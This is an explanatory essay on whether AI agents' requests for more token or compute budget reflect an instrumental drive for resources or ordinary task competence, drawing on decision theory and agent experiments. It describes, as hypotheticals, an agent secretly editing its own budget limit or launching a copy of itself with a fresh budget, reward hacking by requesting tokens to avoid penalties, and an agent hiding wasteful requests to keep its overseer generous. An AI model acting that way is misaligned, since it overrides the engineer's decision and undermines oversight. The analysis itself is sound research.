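# Whether AI requests for more reasoning budget reveal an instrumental drive or ordinary task competence

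## What is a request for more reasoning budget, and what might it show?

A reasoning budget is the limit on the tokens, time or money an AI model may spend on a task. Some AI agents can ask for a larger budget when theirs runs short, and some can raise the limit themselves. These requests interest AI safety researchers because of a prediction, made before such systems existed, that capable agents with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and better thinking, since both are useful for almost any goal. A request for more budget could be a small instance of that tendency. It could also be a competent response to a task that turned out larger than expected, a habit left over from training, or an imitation of how people write when they run short of time.

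### Tokens, agents and budgets

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones. In a standard design, writing each token takes one multiplication for each of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), plus an amount that grows with the length of the text already in view (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*). With 16,000 tokens in view, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, needs about 3.6 billion multiplications per token, slightly more than half of them for looking back over the earlier text. A limit on tokens is therefore a limit on computation, though late tokens in a long job take more computation than early ones.

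Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Together AI, a company that hosts models for developers, describes them as trained to think step by step. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls the tokens in this chain of thought "reasoning tokens." Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface do not see these tokens but do pay for them. The tokens also take up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once.

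An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It writes something, calls a tool such as a code editor or a search engine, reads the result and repeats. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates the tokens an agent uses to carry out the steps of a task from those that support reasoning, planning and checking. Both count as test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering or acting rather than during training. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for what would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Whoever sets a budget before knowing how long the job is will sometimes set it too low, and the agent will then run short for reasons unrelated to its dispositions.

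Developers set these limits in several ways, some much firmer than others. The softest is an effort setting. Anthropic's developer documentation describes it as a control on how many tokens Claude models use, which trades thoroughness against efficiency. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that at the low level, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks where speed matters most. *Adaptive thinking*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, calls the effort level "soft guidance", so a model can exceed it.

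Hard caps leave no such room. OpenAI lets developers limit the total number of tokens a model generates, including hidden reasoning, according to the company guide quoted in a reply in the developer-forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*. A model that reaches the cap stops, sometimes before it has written any visible answer. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes an older control that capped only the reasoning. Claude did not always use the whole allowance, especially above 32,000 tokens, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 Anthropic recommended the effort setting instead. The context window is another limit (Together AI lists 512,000 tokens for MiniMax M3), and an operator can also end a run after a set time, such as an hour. Evaluators also set caps. AISI used to allow 2.5 million tokens per task in its cybersecurity tests and has since run them with 50 million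 or more.

A cap can't prompt a request if the model isn't told about it, because the model just stops when it reaches the cap. Some agents now know their limit, which makes requests possible. *LLM Reasoning Modes (3/6)* (2026), a post on the personal blog maju-tech, describes an Anthropic feature called task budgets, which gives the model a known token budget of at least 20,000 for a whole agentic loop. An agent with that information can work out that it is about to run out of tokens and act before it does.

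### Spending, asking and taking

Suppose a company gives a coding agent 200,000 tokens to repair a billing program. After using 190,000, the agent has found the fault and rewritten the module that caused it, but two of the thirty tests still fail. It tells the engineer in charge that it needs another 50,000 tokens to finish.

Discussions of AI systems that "want more compute" often confuse asking for more budget with wasting the existing budget or raising the limit without permission. The agent might have spent 190,000 tokens on a repair that needed 60,000. That would be wasteful, and perhaps worth knowing about, but within the limit the engineer had set. It might instead have found its limit in a configuration file it could edit and changed 200,000 to 250,000 without telling anyone, or started a second copy of itself with a fresh budget. Both of these workarounds would override the engineer's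 decision, even if the increase were trivial and the repair succeeded.

A system that asks for more budget leaves the decision with someone else. The engineer can look at the two failing tests, compare the price of the tokens with the value of the repair, and refuse. For anyone worried about AI systems escaping control, this makes a request very different from an edit to a configuration file, and the two should be counted separately.

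The line between asking for more budget and taking it depends on the set-up. If a supervising program grants every request automatically, the agent in effect sets its own budget, even if it phrases its messages as requests. An agent whose instructions let it extend its limit up to some ceiling already has permission, so it overrides nobody by doing so. Asking also doesn't prove that an agent has no strong interest in resources, since it may be the easiest or only way to get them.

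### The prediction from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the first well-known statement of the prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, including drives to improve themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. His recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More computation would help it play better, so it forms the subgoal of getting more. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot goes as far as breaking into computers and robbing banks, because its goal covers only chess and it gives no weight to the harm it does along the way. The theory's most frightening examples involve taking resources, but Omohundro also lists trade among the ways an agent might get them from others, so a request is compatible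 with the theory too.

Omohundro's argument for self-improvement applies poorly to a token extension. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he based it on permanence, since a system that improves its algorithms performs better forever after. An extra 50,000 tokens help only until they are used up. His argument for acquiring resources fits better, but it applies only where more resources would help. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that the chess player should try to get more resources if having more helps it play better chess.

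The theory also has a thrifty side, which matters a good deal here. Omohundro expects such agents to make every joule of energy and every bit of storage count toward their goals. His "resource balance principle" holds that an agent should divide its resources so that a little more given to any one part of the system would add the same expected benefit as a little more given to any other. In symbols, if r₁ to rₙ are the resources of the n parts and EU is expected utility (the probability-weighted value of the outcomes), then

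∂EU/∂r₁ = ∂EU/∂r₂ = … = ∂EU/∂rₙ.

Under Omohundro's principle, which he applies to computation among other things, an agent should shift resources toward a part that would gain more from them than the rest. A coding agent that followed it would stop rereading files it already understood and use those tokens on the two failing tests before asking for more. An agent that uses up its budget on rambling and then requests an extension fits Omohundro's description poorly, even though it consumes more.

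The word "drive" has caused some confusion. Omohundro uses it for tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which describes what to expect from an agent by default and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. But he also compared these drives with those of humans and animals, which invites the everyday reading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to the term for this reason. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) notes in a footnote that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves many human goals. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, makes the same point with air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, and no separate urge to buy tickets is needed to explain it.

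Later writers on instrumental convergence usually have Bostrom's formulation in mind. His thesis is that some intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better technology, resources, and cognitive enhancement, which means becoming better at thinking. He includes cognitive enhancement because better thinking leads to better decisions, which make success more likely whatever the goal is.

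Bostrom then heavily qualifies this claim, saying he sees no general reason to expect agents to seek "instrumentally useless forms of cognitive enhancement". For example, an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that never meets a bookmaker may have little reason to make its beliefs consistent. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence itself. And when thinking takes time, effort, storage or processing, an agent may prefer to do less of it. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its own brain. Information can be useless too. In the standard formal model, its value is how much it improves the agent's best expected result, so a fact that will never change a decision has no value. Bostrom assigns cognitive enhancement a very high value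 only in special situations, above all when an agent with nearly unbounded goals is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

On Bostrom's account, a coding agent repairing a billing program has reason to seek more thinking only if the thinking would help with the repair and is worth its cost. But the company pays for the tokens, and the agent may have no stake in the bill. In another footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check the count over and over without end, as long as checking used nothing it needed and it had nothing better to do. Similarly, a coding agent that treats tokens as free could ask for another 50,000 to re-verify a finished repair. It would seem to want computation for its own sake, when in fact it had a modest goal and wrong information about the price of tokens.

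Arbital adds that a helpful step is not necessarily a convergent strategy, because another step might help more. A $20,000 ticket gets a traveller to San Francisco, but so does a $400 one. Instead of requesting more budget, the coding agent could, for example, ask the engineer a question or hand over the repair with a note about the two failing tests.

### Four explanations of one request

The first candidate explanation is a general pull toward cognition, a tendency to seek more thinking capacity across many goals, including when the current task gives no reason for it. On this explanation, the failing tests gave the coding agent an occasion to ask for more budget but did not cause the request. The agent would also have found grounds for an extension if all thirty tests had passed, or if it had been working on a translation or a spreadsheet. This goes beyond what Bostrom's argument strictly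 supports, since his agent seeks better cognition for what it can do with it, and researchers dispute whether wanting budget for a single task already counts as instrumental convergence. Still, a general pull is what people usually fear when they hear that a model has asked for more compute.

Task competence is a simpler explanation. The agent asks for more budget because, and only as far as, the extra budget helps the assigned task enough to justify using it. It has looked at the two tests, estimated that they need roughly 50,000 tokens, and decided that the repair justifies using that many. This requires budget awareness, the ability to estimate how much budget a task still needs and whether the agent can finish it at all. The agent would often be right that more budget would help. When AISI raised total budgets from one million to ten million tokens, performance on software engineering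 tasks rose by about 25%. No model it tested could complete one particular simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, as it can in a repair that comes with thirty tests. A competent agent would therefore ask for more budget on the billing program but not on the medical questions.

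The request could also be a trained habit, meaning behaviour that training rewarded and that the agent now repeats without weighing its value in the case at hand. If runs with larger budgets succeeded more often in training, and training strengthened whatever preceded success, the agent may have learned to ask whenever its remaining budget gets low. Arbital says that an agent would normally have to understand that it is a program and that it does better with more resources to see computing power as useful, but that reinforcing the right actions could lead to similar behaviour without that understanding. Reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, also belongs in this category. For example, if training penalised failed repairs but not runs with a pending request, a model could learn to ask for 50,000 tokens to avoid the penalty, whether or not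 the tokens would help it fix anything.

The last candidate explanation is imitation. The agent may ask for more budget because, in its training text, people near a limit with work unfinished ask for more time, as when a contractor asks for another week or a student for an extension. The figure of 50,000 would then be a round number of the sort people give, not based on an estimate. If imitation is the only cause, the request should depend heavily on how the situation is worded, and a coding agent might ask for an extension that it does not need and does not use.

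These causes probably act together in a real agent. The agent may learn the wording of a request from human text, use it often because of training, and time it by estimating how much work remains. One cause may also grow into another. Arbital gives the example of human curiosity, which helped our ancestors achieve other goals until natural selection made people want to find things out for its own sake. Training could do the same to a habit of asking for tokens, so evidence that a request began as a habit would not by itself rule out a general drive later.

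## When is more thinking worth its cost?

If task competence explains an agent's request for more budget, the extra thinking should be worth more than the time and compute it uses. To check this for a real request, we need a way to calculate the value of thinking. Statisticians and computer scientists developed one decades before language models, partly to decide how long a game-playing program should search before moving.

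### From free information to costly thinking

The calculation starts from a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and traces the idea back to Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson around 1930. Good imagines someone who must choose among several acts and can first make an observation at no cost. Let f(j, k) be the amount that act j adds to expected utility through the cases where the observation has result k. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result, while someone who doesn't look must choose one act for all of them. Looking first is never worse in expectation, because

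Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Running a free test before acting is strictly better than acting without it, unless the same act would be best whatever the result. Suppose a coding agent knows that exactly one of two fixes for a bug will work and considers them equally likely. A free test that tells them apart raises its chance of success from one half to certainty.

Good's theorem only covers observations with negligible cost. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual view that apparent exceptions hide a cost of learning. Once that cost is made explicit, the problem becomes a trade-off between the quality of a choice and the cost of making it. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, explain Good's distinction between two types of rationality. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the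 cost of reasoning, while Type II rationality takes that cost into account.

The same approach applies to thinking, although thinking differs a little from observing because it mostly works out what the agent's existing information implies. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits Good with proposing in 1968 that a chess program could choose what to search by how much the search would improve its decision. Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of computation as the expected gain in the result minus the added loss from reasoning. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care has trouble breathing, and a program must decide whether to recommend a mechanical ventilator. More computation would give a better estimate of the probability that she is in respiratory failure. If she is, though, each delay raises her risk of cardiac arrest, which is the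 main loss from thinking longer.

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of a search as a decision, like a move in the game. Under the resulting rule, as stated in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990), the program keeps doing the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost until none has a positive value, then makes the best move. A computation that can't change which move looks best has no benefit, so the program skips it. Russell tested the rule in the board game Othello, where his program won six of eight games against a conventional program that searched to a depth of six. Eight games are weak evidence of which program played better, but Russell's examined far fewer positions, about 76,000 compared with its opponent's 4.6 million.

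### The value of a request

For an agent that either completes its task or fails, the calculation is short. The value of asking for more budget, V, is

V = (p₁ − p₀) × S − C − I,

where p₁ is the probability of success with the extra budget, p₀ the probability without it, S the value of success, C the price of the extra budget and I the cost of interrupting whoever must approve it. Stopping has a value of zero, as in *Learning to select computations* (2017), so a competent agent asks only when V is positive.

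Suppose the agent repairing a billing program has 10,000 of its 200,000 tokens left and two tests still failing. It has a 0.40 chance of finishing with the tokens it has and a 0.55 chance with another 50,000. A working repair is worth $40 to the company, the extra tokens cost $1, and the engineer can answer the request without interrupting anything. The extra tokens raise the chance of success by 0.15, so the request has an expected net value of 0.15 × $40 − $1 = $5.

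In a different repair, the failing tests might depend on a payment service that the agent cannot run. The same 50,000 tokens would then raise its chance of success only from 0.55 to 0.56, and granting the request would lose $0.60 (0.01 × $40 − $1 = −$0.60). Both repairs are hard and unfinished, and the agent could send the engineer the same message about either.

The break-even point is (C + I)/S. With these prices and no interruption cost, 50,000 tokens must raise the chance of success by at least 2.5 percentage points. An interruption can easily cost more than the tokens. If the engineer had to drop other work to answer, at a cost of $6, even the first request would lose $1, and the agent should hand over the repair as it stands.

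The formula leaves out the value of a partly finished repair, and that value reduces the gain from finishing it. It also assumes that the agent would put the extra tokens to their best use. AISI distinguishes between using compute on one long attempt and spreading it over several shorter ones, and an agent pursuing an approach that won't work may do better to start again. The agent may also estimate the two probabilities badly.

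### Where extra tokens help

AISI's 2026 tests give the best evidence that agents often have good reason to ask for more budget. About 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite required a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some required as much as 50 million. On TerminalBench, a set of software engineering tasks, performance was still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. AISI also estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens, has an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take people about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it reaches the same rate on tasks that take people about four hours.

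Longer tasks need more tokens even when models use them efficiently. For each task, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need, and found that doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by roughly 1.6 to 2. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering. Newer models also gained more from extra compute than older ones, so a request for more budget that makes sense for a new model might be wasteful for its predecessor.

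But these results don't show that an agent should always want more. AISI measured what models could do with more compute, not whether the results justified the price. It also plotted success against tokens on a logarithmic scale, where each mark stands for ten times as many tokens as the last. On this scale, a steady climb means that each equal gain in success takes several times as many tokens as the one before. The curves also average over many tasks. A larger budget raises the average partly by making more tasks solvable, and an agent working on one task needs to know whether its task is among them.

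The returns from more thinking also depend on how an agent organises its work. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built an agent at Meta with a separate controller that reviews progress, proposes next steps and weighs them against the remaining budget. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent passed an average of 71.5% of tests on ProgramBench, which asks agents to reconstruct software. An agent with the same helpers and the same allowance of model calls, but which chose each step in a single call, passed 63.7%. Across their benchmarks, the agent with the controller kept improving over budget ranges where the simpler one levelled off, but at small budgets the controller's own calls could outweigh its benefits. Deciding whether to think also uses computation, so a competent agent wouldn't use many tokens to work out whether a $1 request is worthwhile.

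### Where they stop helping

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, found much earlier limits in a small model. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion weights, on 200 problems each from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition problems) and AIME (an olympiad-level American examination). They cut off the model's thinking after 256 to 4,096 tokens and compared the results with runs allowed up to 10,000.

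On GSM8K and MATH-500, the model needed only 256 tokens of thinking to reach at least 95% of its accuracy in the longest runs. It still got about a quarter of the GSM8K problems and more than a third of the MATH-500 problems wrong, but larger budgets made almost no difference, so these failures would have been a poor reason to ask for more tokens.

In 56.5% of the AIME runs, the model finished its reasoning, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of the problems right. In the other 43.5%, it was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens and got only 11.5% right. A problem's difficulty, judged roughly by its position in the exam, explained less than a fifth of the variation in whether a run finished. So two runs that have both reached 4,000 tokens on hard problems may need opposite decisions about whether to continue, because one is close to an answer while the other is repeating itself.

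It is hard to predict which runs will finish, even with access to the model's internals. Oladri and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do this from the model's internal state early in its reasoning. The best scored about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The figure of 256 tokens probably doesn't generalise far. The estimate for MATH-500 has a wide confidence interval, from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The cap also applied only to the thinking phase, so the model may have done some of its working in the visible answer. In the AIME runs, the model always chose the most likely next token, a setting DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition. That setting may have caused some of the endless runs, and a few might have finished with far more tokens. Still, the study gives a clear case in which a model had unfinished work but gained little from more budget, up to the 10,000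 tokens tested.

### The thinking gain curve

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give a formula for how accuracy rises with budget and then flattens. They study groups of models that debate a question, where every token a model spends reading the others' messages leaves one fewer for its own reasoning. To predict the best group size, they first measure how accurate a single model is when its output is limited to g tokens. They write this as

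p(g) = p_max × φ(g),

where p_max is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited room. The function φ, which they call the thinking gain, is the fraction of that ceiling the model reaches with g tokens. It starts at 0, rises with every extra token and approaches 1. A longer allowance can't hurt in this model, because the agent could always write the same short solution. Real agents don't always stop at the right point, so this is an idealisation.

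The measured curves were S-shaped. Accuracy was close to zero when the limit was shorter than a typical solution, rose steeply around that length and then levelled off. Among the smooth curves that Nguyen and colleagues compared, the Hill function had the lowest overall error:

φ(g) = gᵏ / (gᵏ + g₀ᵏ).

Here g₀ is the budget at which the model reaches half its ceiling, and k sets how steep the rise is.

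Such a curve gives the billing example's success probabilities of 0.40 and 0.55 if the agent's ceiling is 0.8, g₀ is 200,000 tokens and k is about 3.53. These values are invented, and they assume that 0.40 is the chance of success with the original budget. Each extension of 50,000 tokens costs $1, success is worth $40 and interruptions are free. The net values below use the unrounded probabilities.

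| Total budget (tokens) | Chance of success | Net value of the latest extension |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.40 | (original budget) |
| 250,000 | 0.55 | $5.00 |
| 300,000 | 0.65 | $2.83 |
| 350,000 | 0.70 | $1.27 |
| 400,000 | 0.74 | $0.35 |
| 450,000 | 0.76 | −$0.18 |

A competent agent would extend its budget to 400,000 tokens and stop there, even though another extension would slightly improve its chances of success. If each extension cost $2 instead of $1, it would stop at 350,000. If success were worth $400, it would continue to 700,000 at the original price.

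Judging extensions one at a time can fail at the lower end of the curve. The first 50,000 tokens of the job cost $1 and raise the chance of success from zero to about 0.006, which is worth $0.24. An agent that considered only the next 50,000 tokens would never start, although 400,000 tokens cost $8 and bring an expected return of about $29. Hay and colleagues describe the same fault in rules based on the value of a single further computation, which tend to stop too early because changing a decision often takes several computations. They also prove that whenever such a rule says to continue, the best policy is to continue too. So a positive value for the next small extension is enough to justify more thinking, but a negative value doesn't show that a larger extension would be wasteful.

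Hay and colleagues also show that an ideal agent's expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the billing example, certainty of success would be worth at most 0.60 × $40 = $24 more than stopping at the original budget, so at $1 per extension the agent should expect to buy no more than 24. This limit applies to the average, and a single run can go well beyond it. If new results keep cancelling out earlier ones, the agent has as much reason to continue as it did at the start. Several requests in a row are therefore compatible with competence, if each has a positive value when the agent makes it.

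### What competence predicts

If requests for more budget come from task competence, they should become more common as the expected gain from further reasoning rises. A competent agent should also distinguish a run that is close to an answer from one that is repeating itself, even if both have used the same number of tokens.

Requests should also increase with the value of success and decrease with the price of tokens, but only if the agent knows both. Until the engineer states the price, an agent that treats tokens as free has no reason, under Good's theorem, to refuse more thinking that might change its answer.

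The cost of interrupting the engineer affects how many requests to make and how large to make them. Suppose each interruption costs $3. The four worthwhile extensions in the table have a combined value of $9.45, so asking for them separately would lose $2.55, while a single request for all 200,000 tokens would gain $6.45. The single large request is more considerate here, even though it may look greedier than a small one.

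Once more reasoning adds little to the chance of success, a competent agent should stop asking for it and report what it has, even if the task is unfinished. It should also give up any budget it doesn't need. If it receives 200,000 extra tokens and finishes the repair after using 80,000, the other 120,000 can't raise its chance of success, so it has no reason to spend them on repeated checks or keep them for another job. Dahal and colleagues note that stopping early can be sensible and using every call can be wasteful, so they judge an agent's use of its allowance together with its performance.

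### When two explanations predict the same request

An agent that meets these predictions on one task could still have a general drive to think more. Suppose a second agent cares about the repair as much as the first but also values every extra 50,000 tokens at $2, whatever the task. It asks whenever V + $2 is positive. Both agents make the request worth $5, perhaps for the same number of tokens and in the same words, and both use the tokens to fix the tests, so the engineer cannot tell them apart. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, is 1, so seeing the request should not change anyone's view of which agent sent it.

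Sparing use of computation is also consistent with both an instrumental drive and ordinary task competence. Omohundro expected agents with a drive for resources to use them efficiently, so such an agent would also have reason to avoid pointless computation during the repair.

The agents differ on the request that loses $0.60, which the second agent still makes because it values the tokens at $1.40 in total. But an agent with no general pull would also make that request if it wrongly believed the tokens would raise its chance of success from 0.55 to 0.60. A test therefore has to compare requests across many tasks where the experimenter knows the real gain and the agent knows the price. Even then, an agent with a general pull might behave exactly like a competent agent on that repair and not make the losing request, if it expected a wasteful request to make the engineer less generous later.

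## Do agents ask for more budget when they can?

The most direct evidence comes from Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, which describes experiments with an agent that could see its token budget and ask for more. The report has not been peer reviewed, and its main conclusion, that spending controls belong outside the agent, suits Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending. The experiments are still worth examining in detail because few others have let an agent request more budget and counted how often it did.

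### A tool that the agent never used

Ramp used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the coding agent and gave it only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and each had a budget of 50,000 tokens. Ramp first added a live counter to the prompt, along with a warning that going over budget would end the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Neither the counter nor a score that fell as the agent used more tokens made a clear difference to success rates, average spending or the number of turns (passes through the agent's loop).

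Ramp then gave the agent a tool called request_more_budget. In over 5,000 turns, the agent never called it.

The agent probably had good reason to ask for more budget at times. Ramp later assembled a set of 100 tasks from runs that had reached the limit, 50 that the agent would complete with more budget and 50 that it would not. By the value-of-computation standard, a competent agent would ask for more on the first 50 if the tokens were cheap enough. Ramp does not report whether the agent had the request tool on those tasks, but the benchmark was the same throughout.

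How much can zero requests in 5,000 turns establish? If every turn had the same independent probability q of a request, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁰.

With no requests in about 5,000 turns, the 95% upper bound on the request rate would be about 0.06% per turn if each turn were independent. But an agent that ignores the tool on turn 10 will probably ignore it on turn 11 too, since it is working from almost the same text. The number of separate runs therefore matters more, and Ramp does not report it. If runs averaged 25 turns, there were about 200 of them, and the upper bound is about 1.5% per run. An agent also has little reason to ask until its budget runs low. If only 60 of those 200 runs came close to the limit, the upper bound is about 5% for runs where asking made sense.

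Even 5% would be far too low for an agent that noticed when it was running short and judged well what to do about it. It would also be surprising for an agent with a strong general drive to reason more, which would have reason to ask even without a shortage. The bound only covers GPT-5.4 with this prompt and this tool. Ramp mentions further checks with other coding models and other wordings but gives no figures.

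### What the agent did when it had to choose

Next, Ramp stopped the agent at the limit and made it decide whether to continue. In one version, calling the decision tool extended the budget unless the agent added "deny" to end its work. The agent extended the run 97% of the time. When the prompt listed "approve" and "deny" as equal options, the rate fell to 79%.

The 97% rate alone is weak evidence of a general drive for more computation. Refusing meant leaving the task incomplete, and continuing carried no penalty for the agent. A competent agent that saw no reason to save tokens would therefore nearly always continue, as would an agent with such a drive.

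The 18-point drop is more informative because the new wording changed neither the code nor the price of tokens. Neither explanation therefore predicts a drop of that size, but a tendency to accept the default does. Ramp also found that the agent's stated reasons followed the prompt's wording more closely than the state of the work. Some refusals may have been sensible if the agent thought its repair was finished, but the same reason would have applied equally under the first wording.

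### Handing the decision to another model

Ramp suspected that the agent judged its own work too leniently, so it gave the decision about more budget to a separate model, the controller. Ramp showed the controller the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run, but not the agent's own account of its progress. The controller scored 1 for approving a run that then succeeded, 0 for approving one that failed, and ½ for refusing. It therefore maximizes its expected score by approving only when the run has a better than even chance of succeeding with more budget.

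Six models acted as controllers on the 100 tasks described above. The last column below is calculated from the other two, given that half the tasks were of each kind.

| Controller | Approved runs that would succeed | Refused runs that would fail | Implied approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 40% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 48% | 56% |
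| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 52% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 62% | 55% |

Ramp writes that four of the six controllers approved "in almost every case," but these figures imply that every controller approved between 53% and 59% of runs. A controller that approved almost every run would be right about nearly all the runs that would succeed and wrong about nearly all the others. The statement, the figures, or both must be wrong, so the claim that controllers lean heavily toward approval needs better support.

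If the table is right, most controllers had trouble telling the two kinds of run apart. Four were right 49% to 56% of the time overall, which on 100 tasks is indistinguishable from guessing. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did better, at 65% and 67%. All six made the right decision every time when Ramp supplied each task's probability of success, which they then only had to compare with ½. Their difficulty was in estimating that probability from the state of the work.

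They were also easily swayed. A short, correct recommendation from "a colleague" raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 84%, and a wrong one lowered it to 20%. The coding agent seems to have responded to the default in much the same way, by following someone else's suggestion instead of making its own judgement about the work.

### Do agents know how much they need?

An agent can ask for more budget at the right time only if it notices that it will run short. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tests this ability separately from the ability to do the task. The agent first does a task with no budget constraint, and the researchers record every turn and how much budget it uses. They then replay the recording to the same model, stopping after each turn to ask how much more budget it will need. The model answers with a range, such as 600 to 900 tokens, or says that it can no longer finish within the limit.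 The researchers compare each answer with what the recorded run used from that point. Because the model makes its estimates during the replay, the tokens it uses for them don't count toward the run's total.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens
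- Search-R1, questions that can take several searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, with a limit of 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulated business with limits on money, time and storage, which tests budgeting in general more than the budgeting of thought

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, both early and late in the runs. Doing the task well was only weakly correlated with estimating its cost well (about 0.35). On Search-R1, for instance, Opus 4.7 answered the most questions correctly, but Sonnet 4.6's ranges contained the true cost more often.

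The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible in more than 70% of predictions after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then calculated the effect of stopping each run the first time the model called it impossible. This would have saved between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant also raised the most false alarms, calling a successful run impossible in 6.6% of its estimates, compared with 2.2% for Opus 4.7. So the models could give useful information about which runs were failing, at least when asked.

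Some agents in Ramp's experiment may not have asked for more budget simply because they underestimated how much they needed. Suppose the agent repairing the billing program has 10,000 tokens left and needs 50,000, but believes it needs 8,000. It doesn't ask for more, which would be the right decision if its estimate were correct.

This probably doesn't fully explain the lack of requests. If GPT-5.4 recognised failure as late as the models in BAGEN did, it would still have had up to 10,000 of its 50,000 tokens left, which is plenty for a tool call. The difference may be that the models in BAGEN had to give an estimate after every turn, while Ramp's agent would have had to make one unprompted.

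To make a good request, an agent must also judge whether a larger budget would help. In BAGEN, "impossible" means that the run will fail within its limit, whether it needs a little longer or would fail with any budget. A request is justified only in the first case, and most of Ramp's controllers could not tell the two cases apart.

Training can improve some of these predictions. After Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples from Sokoban, its accuracy in predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the cost was harder, and even after reinforcement learning, only 47% of the model's ranges contained the true figure. Similar training also carried over poorly from one task to another. Agents may ask for budget more sensibly once developers train them to, and if requests rose then, we would not need a new drive to explain the increase.

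### Budgets left unspent and budgets used up

An agent that valued computation for its own sake should use what it already has. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with $3,000 of model use and five days for each. The agents could check their spending and the time remaining, and the researchers encouraged them to use the whole budget. One agent used just over a third of its budget and the other about 40%, even though their own reviews rated both papers below the standard for acceptance.

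These agents came close to asking for more time. At the deadline, they submitted their drafts with reports that listed what they would do if they had longer, and the researchers gave them another 24 hours. One agent spent nine of those hours on an experiment that failed, then wrapped up. The other submitted its final draft with two hours left and 59% of its money unspent. The lists may have been requests, but researchers also routinely end papers by suggesting further work.

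Kirgis and colleagues treat the unspent money as a failure of resource awareness. It is also evidence against competence as an explanation, because the papers needed more work and the agents had the means to do it. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar problems. These few runs show that such agents can fail this way, but not how often they do.

Leaving budget unused can also be sensible. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens available for each multiple-choice question. Raising the allowance from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so using more tokens would have helped little.

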